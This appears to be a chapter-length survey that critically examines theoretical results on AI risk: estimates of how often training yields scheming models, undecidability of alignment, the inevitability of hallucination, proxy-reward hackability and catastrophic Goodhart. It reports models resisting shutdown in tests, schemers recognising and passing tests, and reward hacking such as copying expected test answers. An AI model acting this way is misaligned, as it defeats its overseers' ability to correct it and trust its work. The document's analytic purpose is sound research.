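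For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, the estimate of this probability is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about as likely as picking one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The figure describes a random draw that ignores the data, so it doesn't show that training is unlikely to produce such a model. Forecasting what training will produce requires comparing one region with the others that also fit the training data.

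They made one such comparison, using poisoned networks. At the end of training, an image classifier that had learned to fail on certain examples occupied a smaller region than an ordinary one. The difference appeared even on training images where the two networks behaved almost identically. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger region.

Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect scheming. They say they don't know how close their figures are to the true volumes. The simplest form of their method gives answers that are usually millions of orders of magnitude too small, and their improvement reduces the error by an unknown amount. An error of one part in 100,000 in the exponent for Pythia would change the probability by a factor of 10^3,600. They also think that training real networks probably doesn't amount to random sampling from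 the weights that fit, though they find weaker versions of the idea reasonable.

Even exact volumes for individual networks wouldn't settle how common schemers are. One would have to compare the total volume of all the regions that schemers occupy with the total for all other models that train well, and nobody knows how to recognise the schemers' regions. The theorem by Madhow and Wang concerns inputs from the same source as the training data, and Mingard and colleagues classified networks by their answers on images from the same collection. A competent schemer and an honest model give the same answers on such inputs, so neither method would separate them. The poisoned networks failed on ordinary test images, which a schemer would avoid doing.

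Researchers would need two things to separate schemers from honest models: inputs that offer a convincing chance to gain power, and networks capable of recognising one. Pythia 31M is far too weak to recognise such a chance. Networks that might be capable enough are too expensive to train a million times, and their developers usually train them in several stages, with different data and rewards. Carlsmith's gradual changes of goal could occur at any of these stages, but a measure over final weights doesn't include the path training took to reach them.

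### Measured rates of scheming-like behaviour

Researchers can't yet sample training in this way for large models, so they test the behaviour of finished ones. In 2025 and 2026, they measured how often language models resisted shutdown, and staged other situations in which deceiving a user or evading oversight would help a model with its task. Rates of shutdown resistance ranged from nearly zero to 95%. These results show that some current models will, under some conditions, act against the wishes of the people in charge of them.

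A high rate of ignoring stop requests in the shutdown tests doesn't show that a model is a schemer. Carlsmith's schemer has a goal that it acquired in training and that extends beyond the episode, and it behaves well in training to serve that goal. In the shutdown tests, the model's goal came from the prompt. A model that ignores a stop request so that it can finish a maths problem meets neither condition.

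Low rates are also hard to interpret, because a schemer tries to pass tests. Suppose we think a model has a 20% chance of being a schemer, and suppose honest models always pass a certain test. If a schemer recognises the test 95% of the time and misbehaves only when it doesn't, a pass lowers our estimate from 20% to about 19%. If a schemer recognises the test only 10% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 2%. Repeating the test adds little if the model recognises it every time. The value of a low rate as evidence therefore depends on how realistic the test seems to the model, which is hard to establish from outside.

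Google DeepMind ran its shutdown test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which measured that model's behaviour very precisely. But the counting argument is about how often training produces a schemer, and the 1,000 trials provide only one observation for estimating that. The large number of trials can also make us think we know more about training than we do.

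## Proofs that alignment is undecidable and hallucination inevitable

A developer who could prove that a model will behave well would not have to rely on tests that a scheming model might recognise. Some researchers argue that no general method can provide such proofs, because no algorithm can answer certain questions for every program. Others use related arguments to prove that language models will inevitably hallucinate at times, stating plausible falsehoods. Most of these results concern the worst case, such as the program that is hardest to check or the truth that is hardest to learn.

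### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Rice's theorem extends this to any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is never outputting an insult. The theorem doesn't cover having fewer than 1,000 lines, which is a property of the code that a simple program can check.

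In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI. They assume we already have a judge, a program that receives a model's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. They then ask whether a verifier could read any model's code and correctly determine whether the model is aligned.

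Suppose such a verifier exists. We can then write a program, M′, that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on M′'s own code. If the verdict is "aligned", M′ produces an output that the judge rejects. If the verdict is "misaligned", M′ produces only outputs that the judge accepts. The verdict is wrong either way, so no verifier is right about every program.

The formal proof shows that an alignment verifier would also solve Turing's halting problem. To find out whether a program M halts on some input, we would write a second program that first runs M on that input and then behaves acceptably. The second program is aligned if and only if M halts, so we could use the verifier to determine whether M halts. Melo and colleagues credit Manuel Alfonseca and his co-authors with similar proofs about whether an AI system would harm people and whether anyone could contain it.

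The theorem establishes that for every verifier, there is a program that defeats it. It doesn't show how common such programs are or whether training would ever produce one. M′ somewhat resembles a schemer, since its behaviour depends on the verifier's output, but it can do this only because its author gave it a perfect copy of the verifier.

The theorem also does not rule out a verifier that may answer "don't know". If the verifier answers "aligned" only when it has found a proof, it is never wrong, but it will reach no verdict on some programs. Developers could release only the models it approves. Whether it would approve any useful ones depends on how people build them.

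Other writers have drawn much broader conclusions. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) infers from the halting problem that no computer can tell what its own algorithms will produce without running them. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that powerful enough models "will exhibit irreducible and unpredictable behavior". Those theorems rule out a method that works for every system in a class, but an individual system may still be easy to predict. For example, a program can confirm from the code that a simple adding routine will halt and give the right sum.

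### Building programs with a proof

Melo and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to design systems differently. Developers can't sort arbitrary programs into aligned and misaligned ones, but they can start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This produces infinitely many programs, each with a proof that it has the property.

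The simplest construction is a filter. A judge checks each of the model's outputs, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fixed answer that the judge accepts. The system then satisfies the judge on every input, whatever model it contains, as long as the model always halts. This is a "for all" result, but the filter requires extra computation and sometimes replaces a useful answer with a useless one.

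Melo and colleagues acknowledge that most of the difficulty moves to the judge. The proof guarantees only that the judge approves, and if the judge only approximates what people want, the problem of hackable rewards returns.

The model must also halt, and whether it does depends on its design. An ordinary feed-forward network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. But an agent that calls such a network in a loop until its output marks the task as finished may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

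*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the published version of the preprint, resolves undecidability only in a narrow sense. As the preprint explains, a guarantee of halting lets an algorithm decide whether a system is aligned, but it doesn't make the system aligned. If inputs have L bits, the algorithm can run the model on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output. For prompts of 1,000 characters at eight bits each, there are 2^8,000 inputs, or about 10^2,408.

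Every physical computer has a finite memory, so what prevents developers from verifying real models is the amount of computation required, not undecidability in the strict sense. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a computer exhaustively would take a far larger computer, whose own properties would then need checking. This is a good argument against brute force, but the computation a cleverer proof would need depends on the structure of the particular system, and Rice's theorem can't be used to estimate it.

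### A truth constructed to contradict the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a similar method to study language models. They define a "formal world" in which a function f gives the only correct output for each input. A language model is any program that always halts with an answer, and it passes through a series of states as it trains on more examples of f. It hallucinates if every state gives a wrong answer to at least one input. Under this definition, a model hallucinates even if every state answers infinitely many inputs correctly and gets only one wrong.

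The proof is a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor first used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list every model in every state, and every possible question. We then choose the true answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second question, and so on. The table shows the start of such a list, with numbers as answers. The last row contains the true answers, each made by adding 1 to the diagonal answer in the same column.

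| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Each model is now wrong at least once. To make each one wrong infinitely often, we choose the truth for question n to differ from the answers of the first n models. The truth for question 3, for example, must not be 1, 9 or 6, the answers given by the first three models. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, and model 100 is wrong about every question from the hundredth onwards. By applying the same argument to the successive states of a single model, we can prove that for each computable model there is a computable truth on which it errs infinitely often.

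For each model, there is a truth on which it errs, but it doesn't follow that every model errs on the truth about our world. For each computable truth f, there is also a model that never errs, since the program that computes f counts as a language model under the definition.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version, in which there is a single truth that every model gets wrong somewhere. That truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that gets everything right.

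Xu and colleagues extend their result to real models by arguing that the formal world is part of the real world. That isn't enough, because a constructed truth causes errors in practice only if people ask questions whose answers depend on it.

They also identify some ordinary mathematical tasks that exceed the models' computing power, a real limit that doesn't depend on an artificial truth. One task is to list every string of n letters using only two letters. With n = 30, there are more than a billion strings. The time needed grows as 2ⁿ, while the time existing language models take grows much more slowly with the length of the input, so a model that has to answer will fail when n is large enough.

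Their conclusions come with several exceptions. A model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that receives information about f from an outside source, such as a database or search engine. It also doesn't explain errors on problems within the model's computing power.

This last exception covers many of the errors that concern users. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* opens with a judge fining a New York law firm $5,000 after one of its lawyers used ChatGPT to draft a brief that cited more than six invented cases. Checking whether a case exists takes only a lookup, so limits on what programs can compute don't explain that failure.

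### How the inevitability result spread

Scientific American's headline leaves out these qualifications, although the line below it mentions that there are ways to minimise hallucination. Nature ran a similar headline in 2025, *AI hallucinations can’t be stopped — but these techniques can limit their damage*. Suzuki and colleagues cite the Nature article and a Wikipedia entry as examples of the computability results being presented to the public as fundamental limits of language models. They also mention a paper with a related proof, which concluded that people need to "live with" hallucinations.

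*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the theorem with its restriction to a "defined formal world". It describes hallucination as "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability" and argues that developers should try to reduce and manage it rather than eliminate it. This advice is sensible for any system that sometimes errs, but the theorem doesn't show how far developers can reduce errors, which someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know.

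### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

An infinite number of errors can still have a very small total probability. Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer to exactly one string of each length from 10 characters upwards, and that users send the bad string of length n with probability 4⁻ⁿ. The total probability of an error is

4⁻¹⁰ + 4⁻¹¹ + 4⁻¹² + … = (4/3) · 4⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000013,

or about 1.3 in a million. The model errs on infinitely many inputs, as the theorem requires, but almost no query triggers an error.

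Suzuki and colleagues make this point by proving that a certain training method can make the probability of an unacceptable answer to a new input as low as we like, whatever the truth is. This holds if the method receives enough examples, all with acceptable answers, and the examples and the new input come from the same probability distribution. Their theorem and the diagonal result can both be true of the same model.

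The training method in their proof memorises the answer to every question it has seen and returns a blank for any other. This works because very long inputs are rare, so a large enough sample covers nearly all the questions that people will ask. But there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of up to 20 letters and spaces, and in the worst case the method would have to see most of them. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about the structure of language, no method can in general avoid exponentially large data sets.

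They don't claim that real models need that much data, since real language is highly structured. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble, we should blame the data or the training method rather than the diagonal argument. This convincingly answers the claim that computability makes practical failure inevitable. But it gives little reassurance about any actual system, because it proves only that a suitable combination of data and method exists, "regardless of whether it is realistically preparable".

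### Rare errors at scale

Suzuki and colleagues compare hallucinations to errors in data compression, where engineers ignore sequences whose total probability is tiny. Suzuki and colleagues accept that some applications may not tolerate even rare errors. Heavy use can also make a tiny probability matter. A service that answers a billion queries with an error rate of one in a million makes about a thousand errors.

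Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, does a similar calculation for an AI system that fails once in a billion decisions. At 1,000 decisions a second, it fails about once every 11.6 days, or 31 times a year. Yao calls each of these failures catastrophic, but that depends on what the system is deciding, since a failure could be a misspelt name or a fatal dose of medicine.

The argument from scale is sound, but it requires an error rate, which the diagonal theorem doesn't provide. If the bad strings in the example began at 20 characters instead of 10, their total probability would be about 1.2 in a trillion. A billion queries would then produce about 0.001 errors on average, compared with about 1,300 before. The model errs on infinitely many inputs in both cases, so we can't use the theorem to determine which case we are in.

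### A bound that includes a data distribution

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) do prove a result about rates. They study base models, which have been trained to imitate a large body of text but not yet post-trained to act as assistants. They assume that the text contains no errors, which favors the models.

Their proof relates writing true statements to recognising them. We can use any base model as a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Tested on an equal mixture of valid statements from the training distribution and random errors, this classifier has some misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues prove that

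error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces the statements it considers likely and how often the same statements occur in the training distribution.

For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A model that has never seen the birthday can't distinguish the right date from the others, so its misclassification rate on such facts is close to one half, and its error rate can be close to one.

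To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If eight out of ten examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two other people, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. The statistical idea, which goes back to Turing, is that facts seen only once indicate how many facts the sample has missed. For N training examples, the error rate is, with a probability of at least 99%, no lower than

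singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 possible wrong dates and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and 19% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

This result is much closer to a forecast than the diagonal theorem is, because it includes a distribution of questions and gives the fraction the model will get wrong. But the figure applies only if questions come up as often as they did in the training data. The error rate will be lower for people who mostly ask about Einstein and higher for people researching obscure relatives.

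The definition of an error also matters. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the distribution of documents can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, which makes its rates easier to interpret.

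### What the bound implies for chatbots

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". Their bound allows such a system because its δ is large. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training has other objectives and can raise δ.

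They argue that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because of how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that doesn't. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. For example, if a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure.

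The press reported almost the opposite. The Star's *Chatbots cannot stop making up fake facts, OpenAI researchers admit* (2025) told readers to get used to it. The statistics blog FlowingData quoted a Computerworld article saying the research had found three mathematical factors that "made hallucinations inevitable". The paper describes all three (rare facts, models unsuited to the task and computationally hard problems) as causes of error, but the article presented them as proof that no model can avoid it.

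A measured hallucination rate likewise describes one model on one set of questions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, counts letters reliably. These were small tests of models from 2025, but they show how much the rate can differ between two models, even though Xu and colleagues' theorem applies equally to both.

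### When to plan for the worst case

The worst case is sometimes more important than the average, for example when a single failure would be irreversible. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent decisions is about 63%. Developers can accept that if the failure is a wrong birthday, because somebody can correct it. But if the failure could kill many people, they have good reason to want a guarantee that covers every input, even if they think the dangerous inputs are rare.

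Worst cases also matter when somebody is looking for them. Yao mentions Quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. It usually takes on the order of 20 million steps to sort a million items, but it can take on the order of a trillion if the items start in an unfavourable arrangement. Programmers normally ignore this because such arrangements almost never occur by chance, but a person who wants to disable a service can send it one deliberately.

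The same applies to the infinitely many bad strings. Ordinary users hit one about 1.3 times in a million queries, but an attacker who discovers one can send it every time and get a 100% error rate. This changes the distribution of inputs, so Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds unless the training data included similar attacks. A capable AI system could have the same effect without a human attacker if it searches many plans for ones that score well and some of the highest-scoring plans exploit a flaw in the scoring.

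Finally, researchers can use the worst case to design better methods. They can't repeat the largest training runs often enough to measure how frequently a safety method fails, but they can ask whether any model consistent with what they know would defeat it. If they can describe one, they learn which assumption the method depends on and may find a way to remove it, whether or not they believe training will produce that model. Melo and colleagues' filter is an example of a design that comes from this process, since it works for every model that halts.

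Guo (2026) applies the idea to reliability in *The Deterministic Horizon* and treats impossibility results as rules for design. Guo derives a limit on how many steps a transformer can reason through accurately, and puts it between 19 and 31 steps for twelve architectures. If the limit is right, developers can use it to decide when to pass the work to an outside tool, which makes it more useful than knowing that every model fails somewhere.

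### Testing the argument of The Alignment Trap

Yao argues for worst-case reasoning more explicitly than most. A core assumption of the paper is that a system is safe only if someone has proved that it will not cause catastrophic harm on any input. Yao calls average performance "a dangerous comfort" for advanced AI because the stakes are existential, capable systems seek out edge cases, and a deceptive system may behave well only during tests.

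Some of the paper's theorems support caution. One states that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but is catastrophically unsafe on an untested input. This is true for the same reason that several functions fit the data in the three-bit example, and it's a good reason not to treat passing tests as proof of safety.

Another theorem states that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. For problems of this kind, a counterexample is easy to confirm, but no known method quickly rules out counterexamples in every case. Developers therefore shouldn't assume they can verify whatever model they train. Some networks may still be easy to verify, and Yao cites software that has shown promise on specific, limited problems.

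Yao goes much further and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". Even if that were true, we couldn't infer from it how unsafe trained systems will be. Perfectly safe aircraft don't exist either, and Rice's theorem applies to flight-control programs too. Yet Yao cites commercial aviation as the best safety-critical system people have built, with about "6 nines" of safety, or roughly one failure in a million. Yao attributes this to a controlled environment and a century of learning from crashes, and doubts that AI developers will have either advantage. That is a serious reason to worry, but it is based on the history of the two technologies, not on an impossibility theorem.

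The argument about edge cases has a similar gap. Yao writes that powerful systems will seek out edge cases when they "pursue objectives misaligned with human values". The argument justifies preparing for an intelligent opponent if there is a substantial chance that the system is misaligned. But it can't show that misalignment is likely, because misalignment is its premise.

Yao's argument about how common safe systems are depends on a measure. In one theorem, Yao counts all the yes-or-no functions of m input bits and supposes that exactly one is safe. With four bits, the safe share is 1 in 65,536. This measure again weights all functions equally, but training doesn't choose functions uniformly.

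Another theorem states that the weight settings that make a network robustly safe have zero volume. This can't hold for every definition of harm. Suppose that inputs have a limited range and that only outputs above 1 are harmful. Every network whose weights are all close enough to zero then gives safe outputs, and these networks fill a region with positive volume. The proof sketch shows that the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is thin, and the conclusion drawn from this is that a small change can always make a safe network unsafe. But a network well inside the safe region stays safe if the change is small enough.

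Yao supports it with an experiment that drew 50,000 simple linear policies at random. Only 0.372% of them, about 186, were safe, meaning that their probability of causing harm was below the chosen threshold of 1%. If safe policies had zero volume in the space, the draws would almost certainly have found none. The policies were untrained, so to forecast what developers will produce, Yao would need the same measurement for policies trained to avoid harm.

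## The theorem that almost every proxy reward can be hacked

To train a policy, developers need a way to score it. They often can't measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to measure. For example, developers who want working software may reward code that passes a set of tests. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy without achieving what the developers wanted. In one well-known case, a system trained on a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

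*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proved that almost every imperfect proxy reward can be hacked, under its own definition of "hackable". Since 2025, evaluators have repeatedly caught leading language models hacking their tasks. The theorem did not predict this, because it is compatible with any rate of hacking, including zero.

### One bad switch is enough

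Let J_true(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the reward function that describes what people want, and J_proxy(π) its expected total under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call the two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In other words, some switch of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose a programming assistant has only three policies.

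| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward (test score) |
|---|---|---|
| A: leave the program unfinished | 1 | 1 |
| B: write a program that works partly, and copy in the expected answers to the tests | 2 | 3 |
| C: write a program that works, but formats one answer differently from the test | 3 | 2 |

Switching from C to B raises the proxy from 2 to 3 and lowers the true reward from 3 to 2, so this pair is hackable. But training may never make that switch. If it starts at A and stops at C, both rewards rise. If it goes straight from A to B, it ends at a policy that exploits the tests, but the true reward still rises from 1 to 2.

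Skalse and colleagues "make no assumptions about the path through policy space that optimisation takes". They chose a strict definition of unhackability because researchers understand deep reinforcement learning poorly and its results vary from run to run. If a proxy and a true reward are an unhackable pair, no path can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

### Why almost no pair escapes

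A pair of reward functions is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or if one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other pairs are unhackable if we consider all stochastic policies, which can choose their actions at random.

Suppose we change the proxy rewards in the table to 1, 2 and 2. B and C now have the same proxy reward, and no switch among the three policies raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. But suppose the assistant chooses C with probability 3/4 and A otherwise. This mixture has a true reward of 2.5 and a proxy reward of 1.75. Switching from the mixture to B raises the proxy reward to 2 and lowers the true reward to 2, so this pair of reward functions is still hackable.

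The same idea gives a general proof for policies that can choose a plan at random and then stick to it. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives every value in between on each reward. So any other policy π has the same true reward as a mixture with some share α of the best policy, and the same proxy reward as a mixture with some share β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them does better than π on one reward and worse on the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two reward functions rank all policies identically. In the example, α is 1/2 and β is 1 for policy B, so the mixture with a share of 3/4 does better than B on true reward and worse on proxy reward.

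Stationary policies choose each action from the current state alone, so they usually can't stick to a randomly chosen plan. In a hallway, for example, tossing a coin once to pick a direction differs from tossing it at every step. For these policies, the proof uses the discounted visits from the power-seeking theorems. A policy's value is the sum of its discounted visits, each multiplied by its reward, so each reward function acts like a uniform slope across the space of possible visits. Unless two slopes rise in exactly the same direction, one rises and the other falls along some direction. Any set of policies with some volume has room for a small step in that direction.

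Two slopes chosen at random have zero probability of pointing in exactly the same direction, except in the smallest environments. The theorem therefore applies to almost every pair of reward functions, but for each pair it shows only that at least one bad switch exists.

### Restricting the set of policies

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room, it has 2³ = 8 policies, and the proxy is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two rooms more.

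The unhackable version also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a true reward of 1.9 and a proxy reward of 0.9. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1.

The theorem still applies if we consider only sensible policies, such as the set of all policies that come close to the highest proxy reward, or the set of all policies that are nearly deterministic. Skalse's summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds the set of all policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. The theorem covers these sets because each contains a region with volume, however small.

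Skalse and colleagues state that, by contrast, every finite set with at least two distinguishable policies allows some interesting unhackable pair of reward functions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. A set of two policies shows why this condition is needed. Two reward functions that each distinguish the policies either rank them the same way, which makes the functions equivalent, or rank them in opposite ways, which makes the functions hackable. Skalse doubts that the result will help much in practice, because the unhackable proxy may differ only slightly from the true reward. A developer would then need to know the true reward almost exactly to write the proxy.

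### Hackable proxies that do little or no harm

Suppose the robot's proxy reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen. This proxy is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies. But switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward by as much as 0.01, and the policy with the highest proxy reward cleans all three rooms, as the owner wants. The theorem applies to both this proxy and the one in the boat race, so a developer can't use it to tell how much hacking could lower the true reward.

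The definition also counts switches between policies that training is very unlikely to make. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that could solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. That policy would have a high true reward and a low proxy reward, so its existence makes the proxy hackable, even though nobody expects training to start there and move towards clean dishes. They suggest that future work should weight policies by how likely the optimiser is to encounter them, and they warn that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

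Elsewhere, the paper states less carefully that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Hackability alone doesn't justify the second claim, and the same paragraph reports that reward hacking "has usually been avoidable in practice".

Later papers often call reward hacking "inevitable". *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does so for any set of policies with volume, which is correct only if "reward hacking" means that a bad switch exists. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) has a theorem called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which states that as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once. The true reward could therefore keep rising, in which case hacking never sets in.

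*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to a more practical question by comparing only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal under the proxy. The proxy is hackable in this sense only if fully optimising it would leave people worse off than the reference policy would. In the programming example, with A as the reference, the original proxy is not hackable in this sense because B is better than A.

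### Following the path of training

Forecasting harm requires an assumption about how training moves between policies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) looks for training steps where the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls. It points out that the largest gap between the two rewards in a set of policies may differ from the gap an optimiser reaches, which depends on its search method and budget.

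*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically when such steps occur. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy until it reaches the boundary of what policies can achieve, then turns and follows the boundary. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is large enough, moving in this new direction lowers the true reward.

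Suppose training can adjust an answer's accuracy and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The proxy reward is accuracy + 0.2 × length, while the true reward, which reflects what users want, is accuracy − 0.1 × length. If both start at zero and training follows the steepest increase in the proxy, accuracy grows five times as fast as length. When accuracy reaches its limit of 1, length is 0.2 and the true reward is 0.98. After that, only length can grow, and the true reward falls to 0.90. If users minded length ten times as much, the true reward would rise to 0.80 and then fall to zero.

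Both versions are hackable, but hacking one harms users very little, while hacking the other removes everything they had gained from training. The geometry also explains why stopping early helps and why stronger optimisation makes a decline more likely.

A forecast of what training will produce also has to account for how often the model produces each output at the start, which the hackability theorem leaves out. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a bad output that the model initially produces more often than the best one. Even if the proxy gives the bad output only a mediocre score, too low to cause reward hacking, training may stall near it and improve the true reward more slowly.

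### Low average error and high regret

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgements, and it can be very accurate on average.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores every output correctly except one worthless output, which it scores at 2. If the base model produces this output once in a million times, the average error on its outputs is only 0.000002. But a policy that maximises the reward model's score always produces the worthless output. Its regret, the difference between the true reward of the best available policy and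 its own, is 1, the highest possible value.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a policy with high regret can still be beneficial, even though it is far from the best. They propose comparing the policy's value with the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. They also define a much lower reference value, that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and measure how catastrophic a system is by how far it falls from the first value towards the second. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only a tiny part of that distance.

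The usual protection against errors in the reward model is to keep the trained model close to the base model. Developers measure the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σₓ π(x) · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities that the trained and base models produce output x. A model that always produces the one-in-a-million output has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. Training maximises the learned reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

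### Heavy and light tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this protection depends on how common very large errors are. It defines the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if that probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

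Suppose a flawed output has an error of t, and a policy produces it just often enough to raise its average reward by 10. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the base model produces the output with probability t⁻³ (a heavy tail) and with probability e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

| Error t | How often the policy produces the output | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
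|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a policy can reach any average learned reward with a KL divergence from the base model as close to zero as we like. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are no more useful than the base model in the limit, since they behave like it almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though "catastrophic" means only that optimisation doesn't increase the true reward.

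When X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Suppose that we keep only the outputs whose learned reward exceeds a rising threshold, instead of training with a KL penalty. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the average true reward then grows without limit if the error is light-tailed, but ends up where it began if the error is heavy-tailed.

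These theorems come closer to a forecast because they connect the outcome to something researchers can measure. But the theorem about heavy tails and the KL penalty is still an existence result. Kwa and colleagues explain that the useless policies are only one family of policies that score well, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow, which could still improve the true reward. They consider the useless outcome likely under some other arrangements, such as a fixed limit on the KL divergence.

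### What Kwa and colleagues measured

They tested two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and gave Starling another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chatbot. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the chatbot's text were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

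Since random samples rarely include extreme values, they also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 from the chatbot, but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search found nothing like the large gains at small KL divergence in the heavy-tailed column of the table. But it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare errors large enough to matter.

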